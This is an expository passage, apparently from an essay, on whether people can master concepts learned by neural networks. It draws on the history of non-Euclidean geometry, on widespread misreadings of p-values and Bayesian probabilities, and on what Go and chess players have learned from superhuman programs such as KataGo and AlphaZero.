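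In 1915, Albert Einstein gave physicists a reason to use non-Euclidean geometry when he put Riemann's geometry at the core of general relativity, the modern theory of gravity. Poincaré had predicted that Euclid's geometry would always remain the most convenient one. Although he had helped write the dictionaries that translated non-Euclidean geometry into Euclidean terms, he misjudged what people would use the new geometry for.

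Teaching of non-Euclidean geometry came later than its acceptance. Rowe (2006), in *Euclidean Geometry and Physical Space*, describes acceptance as a slow process that had ended only a little more than a century earlier. The English geometry textbooks of the 1880s that Rowe discusses omitted the new geometry entirely. Carslaw (1910), in *The Bolyai-Lobatschewsky Non-Euclidean Geometry*, noted that even the simplest version was still hard to present in an elementary way. Routine teaching is hard to date, but college students had Harold Wolfe's *Introduction to Non-Euclidean Geometry* by 1945.

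Leading geometers accepted non-Euclidean geometry about 40 years after 1829. It was generally accepted after about 70 years and found a place in physics after 86. Routine teaching probably took about a century. Quantum mechanics was stranger and could not be derived from accepted physics, yet it became a normal part of a physicist's training in about a quarter of that time. Physicists could check it against experiments straight away, while Lobachevsky's geometry had no comparable use for decades. Evidently, an idea can be stated briefly and derived in full and still be slow to gain acceptance.

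### A dictionary for a machine-learned concept

Supporters of the precedent argument need this kind of translation more than anything else in the three revolutions. It shows that an idea can be counterintuitive and still be expressed exactly in terms people already understand. If every important machine-learned concept had a dictionary of half a dozen entries, people could learn the dictionary first and develop the intuition later.

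For a network, the left-hand column would list patterns of activation and the right-hand column would list things people can already describe. The dictionary would also have to preserve the relations between entries, which is much harder than labelling them one at a time. Suppose researchers translate one pattern as "floppy ears" and others as "spaniel" and "basset hound". Strengthening the "floppy ears" pattern while the network processes a picture of a long-haired dog should make the "spaniel" pattern more active. If the dog has short legs and a long body, the "basset hound" pattern should become more active instead. If the patterns don't affect each other as the translated words imply, the translation is wrong, even if each label fits the pictures that activate its pattern.

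Geometers could check a dictionary by testing a short list of postulates, because the translations of infinitely many theorems then followed by deduction. A network has no postulates to test, so researchers test a translation on many inputs, but success on those does not prove that it holds for the next one. Small errors also add up over a line of reasoning. If each step relies on an entry that is right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, a hundred steps will all be right only about 37 percent of the time.

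A network's weights and sums are already a complete dictionary in familiar arithmetic, but that dictionary can contain billions of numbers. The precedent argument requires a short dictionary, and nothing guarantees that one exists.

A rule that takes twenty yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer must assign an answer to each of 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of inputs. Specifying an arbitrary rule of this kind therefore takes about a million yes-or-no choices. A text of a thousand characters, from an alphabet of a hundred, can encode only about 6,644, so almost none of these rules can be stated in a text that short, whatever language people write in. Training does not choose rules at random, and a network that has learned from an orderly world may well have learned orderly rules. That gives researchers reason to hope that its concepts can be stated briefly, but they still have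 to show this for any particular concept.

Whether a translation is complete also depends on the vocabulary chosen. Beltrami also translated the new geometry into that of the pseudosphere, a trumpet-shaped surface in ordinary space. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Beltrami interpretation* explains that the pseudosphere covers only part of Lobachevsky's plane, and that no regular surface in ordinary space can represent all of it, which David Hilbert proved in 1901. The disc represents the whole plane because it doesn't use ordinary distance. Someone who insisted on surfaces with ordinary distances could have concluded, wrongly, that the new geometry had no complete translation.

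Even a short translation between two theories can take a long time to find. Gauss made notes in the early 1840s that connected the new geometry to a surface of negative curvature, but did nothing with them. Cayley published a way of measuring distance in 1859 without realising that one case of it was Lobachevsky's geometry. When Klein suggested a connection at a Berlin seminar in 1870, he was told that these were two very different ways of thinking, and he was discouraged enough to drop the idea for a while. All of them could read both theories, because other mathematicians had written them down. With a neural network, somebody has to work out what its concepts are before anyone can translate them.

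## Statistics: methods that spread faster than understanding

Of the three revolutions, statistics gives the least reason to hope that people will master machine-learned concepts. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics use statistical methods every day, yet most of those tested on their understanding, including many who teach statistics, misinterpret the results these methods produce.

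### From Bayes to the journals

In 1763 Richard Price sent the Royal Society a paper by the late Thomas Bayes, an English minister. The paper gave a rule for reasoning backwards from an observation to the probability of its cause. Pierre-Simon Laplace found the rule independently in 1774 and applied it widely. In the 1830s and 1840s the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet applied the bell-shaped curve that astronomers used for measurement errors to human bodies. Francis Galton introduced correlation in 1888, and in 1900 Karl Pearson published a test of how well data fit a hypothesis.

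Ronald Fisher's handbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) gave biologists recipes and printed tables for carrying out tests without deriving them. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, Karl's son, published a rival theory of testing. Psychologists took up testing quickly. *The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) recounts that by 1962 the editor of a leading psychology journal had made significance tests a condition of publication. *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing* (Nickerson, 2000) calls such tests arguably the most widely used way of evaluating hypotheses in the behavioural and social sciences.

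People discovered all of these ideas, and the central ones can be stated briefly. Bayes' rule fits on one line. The p-value, the main number in Fisher's method, can be defined in one sentence as the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis under test is true. Researchers call a result "significant" when its p-value falls below a chosen threshold, usually 5 percent.

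### Nine heads in ten throws

Statisticians have proved their theorems but have never agreed on what a test is for. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten throws, and we want to know whether it is fair. A fair coin gives nine or ten heads in 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences, so the p-value is about 0.011. Fisher regarded the p-value as a measure of the evidence against this particular coin being fair.

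Neyman and Pearson objected that Fisher considered only one hypothesis. They wanted a rule, fixed before the first toss, for deciding between two, such as a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Someone who calls a coin biased after nine or more heads in ten tosses will call about 1.1 percent of fair coins biased and miss about 26 percent of biased ones. These are error rates over many coins, and on Neyman's view they do not give the probability that any particular coin is biased.

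Bayesians do calculate that probability, but they must start with an estimate of how likely the coin was to be fair before it was tossed. If the coin came from a drawer in which one coin in a thousand is biased, it is still about 96 percent likely to be fair after nine heads. If half the coins in the drawer are biased, it is about 2.5 percent likely to be fair, although the p-value is 0.011 in both cases.

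More mathematics would not settle this dispute. Mayo (2024), a philosopher of statistics, describes Fisher's tests and those of Neyman and Pearson as essentially identical mathematically but based on different philosophies. The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* describes a continuing debate between Bayesians, frequentists (who combine Fisher with Neyman and Pearson, rather uneasily) and a school that relies on likelihoods alone. Beltrami's translation showed doubters that Lobachevsky's geometry was consistent, but nobody has found anything comparable for statistics. Researchers could likewise prove what a pattern in a neural network computes and still be unable to agree on what they may conclude from it.

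Most students never hear about the dispute. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, severe critics of the merged procedure, psychology textbooks combined the rival theories into a single method and usually left out the names of the people who had disagreed. One textbook author, Hays, included a chapter on Bayesian statistics in his second edition and then dropped it. He told Gigerenzer that his publisher had wanted a cookbook with no hint that other methods existed.

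### What trained users think a significant result means

In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, first published in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) asked people at two psychology meetings to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had given a significant result, with a score of 2.23 where 1.96 is enough. They then asked how likely another 10 people, analyzed separately, would be to give a significant result on a more lenient test that requires only 1.645. The median answer was about 85 percent.

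The true chance of success is about 47 percent if the real effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested. The expected score is proportional to the square root of the number of people, so for 10 people it is 2.23/√2, or about 1.58, which is just short of 1.645. The respondents expected a small sample to be much more reliable than it is.

Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, tested people at six German universities. They described an experiment with a p-value of 0.01, asked which of six statements followed from the result, and warned that possibly none did. All six were false. The table gives the percentage of each group that accepted each statement.

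| False statement | Psychology students (44) | Academics not teaching statistics (39) | Statistics teachers (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test has disproved "no effect" | 34 | 15 | 10 |
| It gives the probability of "no effect" | 32 | 26 | 17 |
| It has proved that there is an effect | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| It gives the probability of an effect | 59 | 33 | 33 |
| It gives the probability that rejecting "no effect" is a mistake | 68 | 67 | 73 |
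| 99 percent of repeat experiments would be significant | 41 | 49 | 37 |
| Accepted at least one | 100 | 90 | 80 |

The last row is a harsh measure because it counts anyone who got even one of the six statements wrong. The teachers got about four right on average, but nearly three quarters of them accepted the fifth statement, a larger share than among the students. The coin from the drawer shows why that statement is wrong. If one coin in a thousand is biased, someone who calls the coin biased after nine heads has about a 96 percent chance of being mistaken, even though the p-value is about 1 percent.

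Warnings do not seem to help much. In 1995 Falk and Greenbaum had Israeli psychology students read a well-known article about these errors and then answer a similar multiple-choice question. Only 13 percent chose the correct answer, "none of these."

The fullest recent survey is *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* by Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026). They reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians. One of the studies, *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals* (Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel, 2022), asked whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the hypothesis's probability. According to the 2026 review, 10.7 percent of the doctoral students and 12.5 percent of the statisticians and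 epidemiologists answered both parts correctly.

Many reformers have recommended replacing p-values with confidence intervals. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 percent of the time. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about such an interval. About 2 percent rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Intervals do prevent some mistakes. In Australian studies that the review describes, 39 percent of students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when it was presented as a test, compared with 13 percent when it was presented as an interval.

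Some of these error rates are less reliable than they look. The 2026 review found surveys with ambiguous questions, and a few in which the researchers had marked a wrong answer as correct. One survey asked what a p-value is and offered three definitions, all incorrect. Still, these flaws hardly suggest that the subject is well understood. The blog post *The meaning of ‘statistical significance’ and of p-values* reports a 2019 finding that 89 percent of introductory psychology textbooks described statistical significance incorrectly.

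The misreadings may often be harmless. When little is known in advance, a Bayesian calculation of a simple average gives nearly the same range as a confidence interval, so people who read the interval as a 95 percent probability are not far wrong. But poor understanding has led to poor experiments. In 1962 Jacob Cohen reported that studies in a major psychology journal had, on average, about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer checked the same journal 24 years later, the chance had fallen, and only 2 of 64 researchers had mentioned the issue.

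Statistics therefore fits the second premise of the precedent argument badly. Its users can follow a recipe, and software now does the arithmetic, but few can explain the result, much as a Go player can copy a program's move without knowing the reason for it. Universities can also run statistics courses for decades while the teachers pass on their own mistakes, so a course on a machine-learned concept would show that people had mastered it only if somebody tested what the students understood.

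Compact definitions did not prevent these problems. The definition of a p-value is about as short as Born's rule, yet physicists do much better with Born's rule than researchers do with p-values. One likely reason is that physics students get feedback from experiments. A psychologist who misreads a p-value gets the same number from the software as a colleague who reads it correctly, and may never discover the mistake.

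### Eight women out of 103

Medical testing shows how far wrong a trained person can go with perfectly accurate information. Suppose 1 percent of women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80 percent of the women who have cancer and for 9.6 percent of those who do not. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer:

*P*(cancer, given a positive result) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

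*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites an earlier report by David Eddy in which 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer given a positive test result between 70 and 80 percent. The correct answer was 7.8 percent. The physicians had apparently confused this probability with the chance of a positive result given cancer. Someone who reads a concept out of a neural network could make the same kind of mistake. Even if they read the concept correctly, they could base a decision on a probability ten times too high.

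The same information is much easier to follow as counts of people. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So about 103 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer, which is again 7.8 percent. Most of the positive results come from women without cancer because there are so many more of them.

The chance that someone who tests positive has a disease can depend more on how common the disease is than on the quality of the test. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) gives the example of a coronavirus test that detects 80 percent of infections and correctly clears 98 percent of uninfected people. When 5 people in 10,000 are infected, someone who tests positive has a 2 percent chance of being infected. When 1,000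 in 10,000 are infected, the chance is 81.6 percent.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested whether counts help. They gave 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule, 15 problems of this kind, each in two versions a week apart. They marked a solution correct only if the student reached the exact answer and showed a valid method in the written working. Students got 16 percent of solutions right when the problem gave the usual three percentages, and 46 percent when it gave the same facts as counts. In a shorter version that left less to calculate, switching to counts raised the share from 28 to 50 percent.

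Counts help partly because they reduce the arithmetic. The student only has to divide 8 by 8 + 95, because those numbers already reflect how rare the disease is. Percentages lack this advantage even when they describe groups of people. In a second, smaller study, students did no better with "1 percent of women" than with "a probability of 1 percent".

Counts help doctors too. In a later study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), physicians got 46 percent of such problems right when they saw counts. Other researchers have confirmed the effect but often found it to be smaller. McDowell and Jacobs combined the available studies in 2017 and found that 4 percent of people solved the problems with probabilities and 24 percent with counts, so three quarters still failed with counts. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, repeated the comparison with 342 college students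 and found that counts mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

Training can add to the gain. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* reports that Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to put probabilities into Bayes' rule and others to turn them into counts. Almost nobody could solve the problems beforehand. Afterwards, about 60 percent of answers were correct in the first group and 75 to 90 percent in the second. Five weeks later, the first group had dropped to around 20 percent, while the second had kept most of its skill. People who learned the rule still got about 70 percent right if they were paid for correct answers, and some of them had practised in the meantime. So people could learn the rule, but they soon lost it without a better format or a reason to practise.

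These findings have been slow to change medicine. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 German physicians and 56 students eight problems stated in percentages. On each problem, between 65 and 93 percent of the answers were wrong. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that combined accuracy with confidence. Senior physicians scored higher than junior ones, but that comparison is rough because the study included only 30 physicians.

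The experiments with counts are the most hopeful part of this history for the precedent argument. Some machine-learned concepts that seem alien may only be badly presented, and a better format could help people understand them who would otherwise give up. But a good format can go unused for a very long time. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that their easy version of the rule corresponds to a proposition in Bayes' 1763 paper, while social science textbooks still taught the harder version.

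## Go and chess: what players learned from superhuman programs

In Go and chess, programs found the new ideas first, largely by playing against themselves, and the best human players have been trying to learn them ever since. This differs from the earlier cases, in which physicists, geometers and statisticians learned their new ideas from other people.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that combined two neural networks with a search through possible continuations, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals considered such moves bad because they give the opponent a lot of territory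 along the edge. The estimated chance of a professional playing this one was about one in ten thousand. But within months, according to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), professionals were experimenting with early fifth-line plays.

Leading geometers took about forty years to accept Lobachevsky's geometry, so trying out a new move within a few months is very quick. But players can try a move before they understand when it works. A Go player who saw AlphaGo win with a fifth-line shoulder hit knew that the move could be good, but still had to work out when to play it.

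Players also learned whole sequences. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, describes the training of AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without any human games. Over 40 days it rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had developed, and then found variations that nobody knew. Top players now study those variations, and Silver says they have become the norm in competitions.

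### Grading 5.8 million moves

Ratings cannot show whether professionals have become better at Go, because they only compare players with one another. If everyone improves equally, ratings stay the same. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) instead used KataGo, a free superhuman program, to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after its own best move and after the move the player made. The score for the human move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's choice would give the player a 52 percent chance of winning and the actual move gives 49 percent, the score is 97.

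They measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the collection. The earlier that move comes, the more novel the game. As the collection grows, the first new move should come later.

The quality of human Go play barely changed between 1950 and 2016. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Games also began to leave known sequences earlier, although the long-run trend had been to leave them later.

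The average improvement was about 0.6 percentage points per move. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the improvements add up to about 18 points. Very roughly, if a typical professional from the later period played one from the earlier period in an even game, then after 60 moves the later player would have about a 68 percent chance of winning, assuming both played the rest of the game as well as KataGo.

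Not everyone is impressed, perhaps partly because people cannot play out the rest of a game as well as KataGo. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with these programs, writes in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the data of Shin and colleagues suggest a minimal effect on human performance. The measure is compatible with that view. It covers only the opening, which Shin and colleagues chose because players seemed to learn most from AI there. Professional games often last more than 200 moves, so a player may gain an advantage in the opening and lose it later. KataGo also evaluates the moves, so a player who adopts its preferences will score higher. Those preferences are mostly sound, because KataGo is far stronger than any person, but some of the 0.6-point gain could be a matter of style.

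Novelty played a smaller role than the study's title suggests. Before superhuman AI, the first new move of a professional game, the one that left known sequences, scored about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points. New moves had become almost as good as other moves, but not better. Only one move per game counts as new in this sense, so nearly all the improvement came from the rest. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI improved play by making players more adventurous or in some other way.

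AI probably caused the improvement, since the standard of play had been flat for 66 years and rose just when the programs appeared. This can't be confirmed, because there was no comparison group of professionals who went without AI.

### How much of it is copying

A player could get higher marks just by memorising KataGo's moves. That would meet the grade of "using" at best, and only in positions the player had already studied. Shin and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways.

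About 40 percent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed these, the quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016. Quality also rose in the moves that players made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. And it rose up to about move 50, although 99 percent of games were unique by move 21, so players were facing positions that no professional in the collection had faced before. The researchers also generated 600,000 moves with a superhuman program and added them to the records as though they had been played before 2016. Any new moves that professionals had copied directly from such games would then no longer have counted as new, but the novelty trend hardly changed.

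These tests rule out the crudest kind of copying but are less effective at ruling out copying in one corner of the board. A position can be unique as a whole and still contain a corner that the player has memorised from a program. A player may also remember a program's second choice, or a general habit such as playing on a certain point early, without knowing what makes it good. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, and the evidence supports this.

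Accounts from professional Go suggest that players both copy AI and try to understand it. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports that players now train to reproduce AI's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasons for them, and that competing professionally without AI has become practically impossible. The world's top player, Shin Jinseo of Korea, starts the day by opening KataGo and following the blue spot that marks its suggested next move. Live in the Future quotes him calling this "almost like an ascetic practice". He also rearranges the stones to try to work out the reasons for the program's moves.

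Go programs give players little help in understanding why a move is good. One commenter on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* complains that the programs don't communicate off the board, and that their great strength makes them worse partners for reviewing a game. Oppenheimer's students could ask what a lecture had meant, but a Go player can only ask KataGo what it would play next. Repeating this for the moves that follow sometimes makes the reason for the first move clear.

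### A rematch with a head start

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo played KataGo in a best-of-three match. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Yangcheng Evening News of Guangzhou, describes him as the player who has gained most from AI. He spends more than ten hours a day with it, and his moves match its suggestions 37.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 percent. (The 40 percent in the study of old games covers only the first 60 moves, so the figures are not comparable.)

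The organisers let him start with two stones on the board, the usual way to even out a game between a stronger and a weaker player. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game. He said afterwards that KataGo's first move had been completely unexpected and had made all his preparation useless. He kept some of his lead until he made a slight mistake on the 90th move, and KataGo took over from there.

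Shin Jinseo recovered to win the match with a two-stone head start. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that this was the first series a person has won against an advanced engine. After years of full-time study, the best student of these programs is still far from matching them and needs a handicap to compete with one.

Some of the remaining gap between human players and programs may have nothing to do with concepts. KataGo reads out thousands of continuations without tiring, and a person who had learned every concept it uses would still calculate more slowly. Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from concepts and how much from calculation. Lee Sedol, now retired, emphasises the progress players have made. The Korean reporter 장 (2026) writes in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* that Lee described the difference between himself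 and Shin Jinseo as that between heaven and earth, and said Go had shown how fast people's ability rises as they understand and study AI.

### Looking for a concept inside AlphaZero

Go players learned only from the programs' moves, which are outputs. Microscope AI is harder because it requires extracting a concept from the network itself and teaching it to a person. A study of chess has attempted both steps.

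According to Google DeepMind (2026), AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, mastered the game within hours, and beat the best specialised chess programs of the time. Its network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and its search uses the network to explore lines of play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers can read many familiar human chess concepts from the network's activations, even though AlphaZero never saw a human game.

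Familiar human concepts may fade in the deeper layers of a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different chess network, one that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which they describe as drifting toward "alien representations". If half the test positions contain a concept, guessing at random also gives 50 percent accuracy, so the result shows that human concepts are hard to find in the deeper layers but doesn't show what the network has in their place.

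In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people do not, the set *M* − *H*. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations of one layer, meaning a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its number and adding the products gives the strength of the concept in a position.

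To find such a list without knowing what the concept is, they used AlphaZero's search. In any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. The researchers reasoned that if the preferred line is part of a plan, some concept should be more present along that line than along the rejected ones. If *z*⁺ stands for the activations after each move *t* of the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those of a rejected line, the task is to find the list **v** that solves:

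minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|, such that **v** · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · *z*⁻ₜ for every move *t*

The first part keeps the list of numbers simple, because the easiest way to make their sum small is to set most of them to zero. The second part requires the concept to score at least as high along the preferred line as along the alternative at every step. When AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

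A toy network with three neurons shows how this works. Suppose their activations are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the preferred line and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 in the rejected one. The list (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so it separates the lines using only the first neuron. The list (1, −1, 0) also separates them, with scores of 0.7 and −0.5, but it costs twice as much, and shrinking it until the gap is again 0.8 still leaves it a third more expensive. The third neuron is no use, since it does the same thing in both lines. (In practice one has to insist on some minimum gap, because a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy every inequality for free.)

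Problems of this kind are called convex, which means roughly that if no small change improves a solution, it is the best one overall. A computer can therefore solve them reliably, even for a layer with 16,384 neurons. To reduce the risk of picking up noise, the researchers compared the preferred line of play with several rejected lines that branched off at different moves.

The researchers also narrowed their search to particular layers and positions. They passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in each set of activations. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, about 5 percent more. Another late layer also had a higher count for AlphaZero's games, by a smaller margin, so they searched those two layers. They concentrated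 on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would score about 61 percent against the weaker one. AlphaZero was still learning something about these positions near the end of its training.

### Two filters

The search produced many candidate concepts, some of which would be ordinary chess knowledge or quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only the concepts that another network could learn.

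The second network, the student, was a snapshot of AlphaZero from partway through training. For each concept, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions that exemplify the concept because they satisfy its inequalities. They picked the latest snapshot that chose the same move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20 percent of those positions. They trained this student to imitate AlphaZero on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. Students improved much more with this training than with the control, which used random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student was as good at the concept as AlphaZero had become after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training.

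This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. The next removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts for lack of novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's list of numbers from the main directions in the human games, and then from the main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. About 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates survived both filters.

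The novelty test is ingenious, but it doesn't measure whether grandmasters understand an idea. It shows that the idea shows up more strongly in AlphaZero's games than in grandmasters' games, as measured by AlphaZero's own network. A grandmaster could understand the idea well but rarely get the chance to play it, or avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game against a human opponent.

### Four grandmasters

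The last stage was to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players worked on the same one.

In the first phase, the player tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept, each a prototype of that concept. In the second, the player saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, the player tried four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

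| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 out of 16 better than 7 out of 15.) Nearly half of the total gain came from the player who had started with no correct answers.

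The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That error seems too small given their own counts. With 2 concepts down and a total gain of 11 puzzles, an ordinary calculation that treats each concept as one observation gives a standard error of at least 0.3. A cruder check ignores the 3 unchanged concepts. If the teaching had done nothing and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, 8 or more of the other ten would rise about 5.5 percent of the time. So the evidence that the players improved is decent but not strong.

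Even if the grandmasters had certainly improved, it would be unclear what they had learned, because they had no control like the one used for the student networks. Nobody showed a comparable player AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions and then gave that player the same final test. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, so they could not save the easy ones for last, but with four puzzles per concept, one phase could still have been easier by chance.

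The missing control matters because the grandmasters may have improved without learning any particular concept. After seeing a dozen solutions that violate normal principles, a player may start looking for odd moves everywhere and so find more of AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but argue that players at this level search for unobvious ideas all the time and so are harder to influence in this way than weaker players. That is plausible, though the baseline scores suggest that the players had not been searching for ideas quite this unobvious. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

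### A bishop that goes the long way round

The players received positions and moves, with no definition or label for any concept. Schut and colleagues note that a truly new concept might need a new word. They avoided this problem by teaching through examples, which is how chess players often learn.

One of the puzzles illustrates how a concept looks from outside. The grandmaster moves a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero's line brings the bishop to the same square by way of another, where it provokes Black into pushing a pawn one step to drive it off. White loses nothing by the detour, and the pawn ends up on a slightly worse square, which makes Black's king less safe. A few moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice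 would lose.

A strong player can follow all of that. The second puzzle for the same concept causes the difficulty, because it involves a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, but no bishop detour. The researchers describe the common idea as something like using tactics to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, often while improving the placement of the pieces. Much good chess fits that description. They acknowledge that their explanation may not fully capture the concept, and that what the two examples have in common is perhaps not immediately clear.

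On this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four. The grandmaster seems to have learned something, but neither the player nor the researchers could write it down as a compact statement that a third person could apply. The closest thing to a derivation was AlphaZero's lines, which show that a particular move works in a particular position. In terms of the four grades, the players could check the ideas with AlphaZero's help and sometimes use them. Their comments show that they could also explain individual moves, such as why a queen is well placed on a certain square. Nobody has yet explained a whole concept or tried to teach one to ordinary chess players.

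### What the teaching filter leaves out

The filter for teachability passed only concepts that a student network could learn from a small set of examples, and the grandmasters then had to learn concepts from a small set of examples too. A good result would therefore show that people can learn concepts of this kind, but it would be little evidence about the concepts the filter removed.

The comparison is a little unfair because a student network is not a person. A concept that is easy for an earlier AlphaZero could baffle a human, as some of the 13 concepts apparently did. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, discusses a concept that was not learned and puzzles that may be intrinsically hard for humans. The filter may also have thrown away concepts that were hard for the network but would have been easy for people.

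Schut and colleagues connect the 97.6 percent figure to their choice of a student that did not yet know the concept, so many of the discarded candidates may have been things that even early versions of AlphaZero could do, or quirks of single positions. The main paper does not separate these from concepts that a student tried and failed to learn, so the figure does not show what share of AlphaZero's concepts are too hard to teach.

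The grandmasters' scores describe only the concepts that passed the study's filters. The researchers did not draw their 13 concepts at random from *M* − *H*, so we cannot infer from the study what share of *M* − *H* people could learn. If AlphaZero has concepts that take thousands of examples to convey, or that make sense only together with fifty others, this method would have discarded them before any grandmaster saw them. It would also have missed any concept that does not correspond to a single direction in one layer, a limit the researchers point out. The history of science has the same selection effect, but here the researchers recorded how they made the selection.

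The chess study modestly supports the weak conclusion of the precedent argument. Researchers extracted from a network's activations a few ideas that seem to have been absent from human play, and people learned to use them at least some of the time. The study does not support the strong conclusion, and does not claim to.

### Advantages of a board game

Go and chess players had help that people in most other fields would lack. First, they could quickly test their explanations of a program's moves. A Go player who thinks that KataGo's move works only because of a weak group on the left can remove the group and see the new win percentages within seconds, so a wrong guess wastes little time.

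Everyone also agrees on what winning a game means, and the program that produced an idea can grade anyone's attempt to use it. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly for this reason, and remark that the value of a new concept is harder to establish at the frontiers of science or medicine. If a network trained on medical records had a concept that no doctor had thought of, testing whether a doctor had grasped it could require a clinical trial lasting years.

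The learners were also highly motivated. The four grandmasters had spent their lives on chess and were among the best few dozen players in the world. Professional Go players study the programs for hours a day because they would lose games and income if they didn't. A large network may have millions of features, and nobody is likely to study each one as closely as Shin Jinseo studies the blue spot.

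Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters limited time and a fixed set of lines to study. They suggest that players might learn more if they had no time limit and could play their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds. Players could then explore why a natural move fails, which a list of correct moves often leaves out.

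## The Jacobian counterexample: a short answer explained within days

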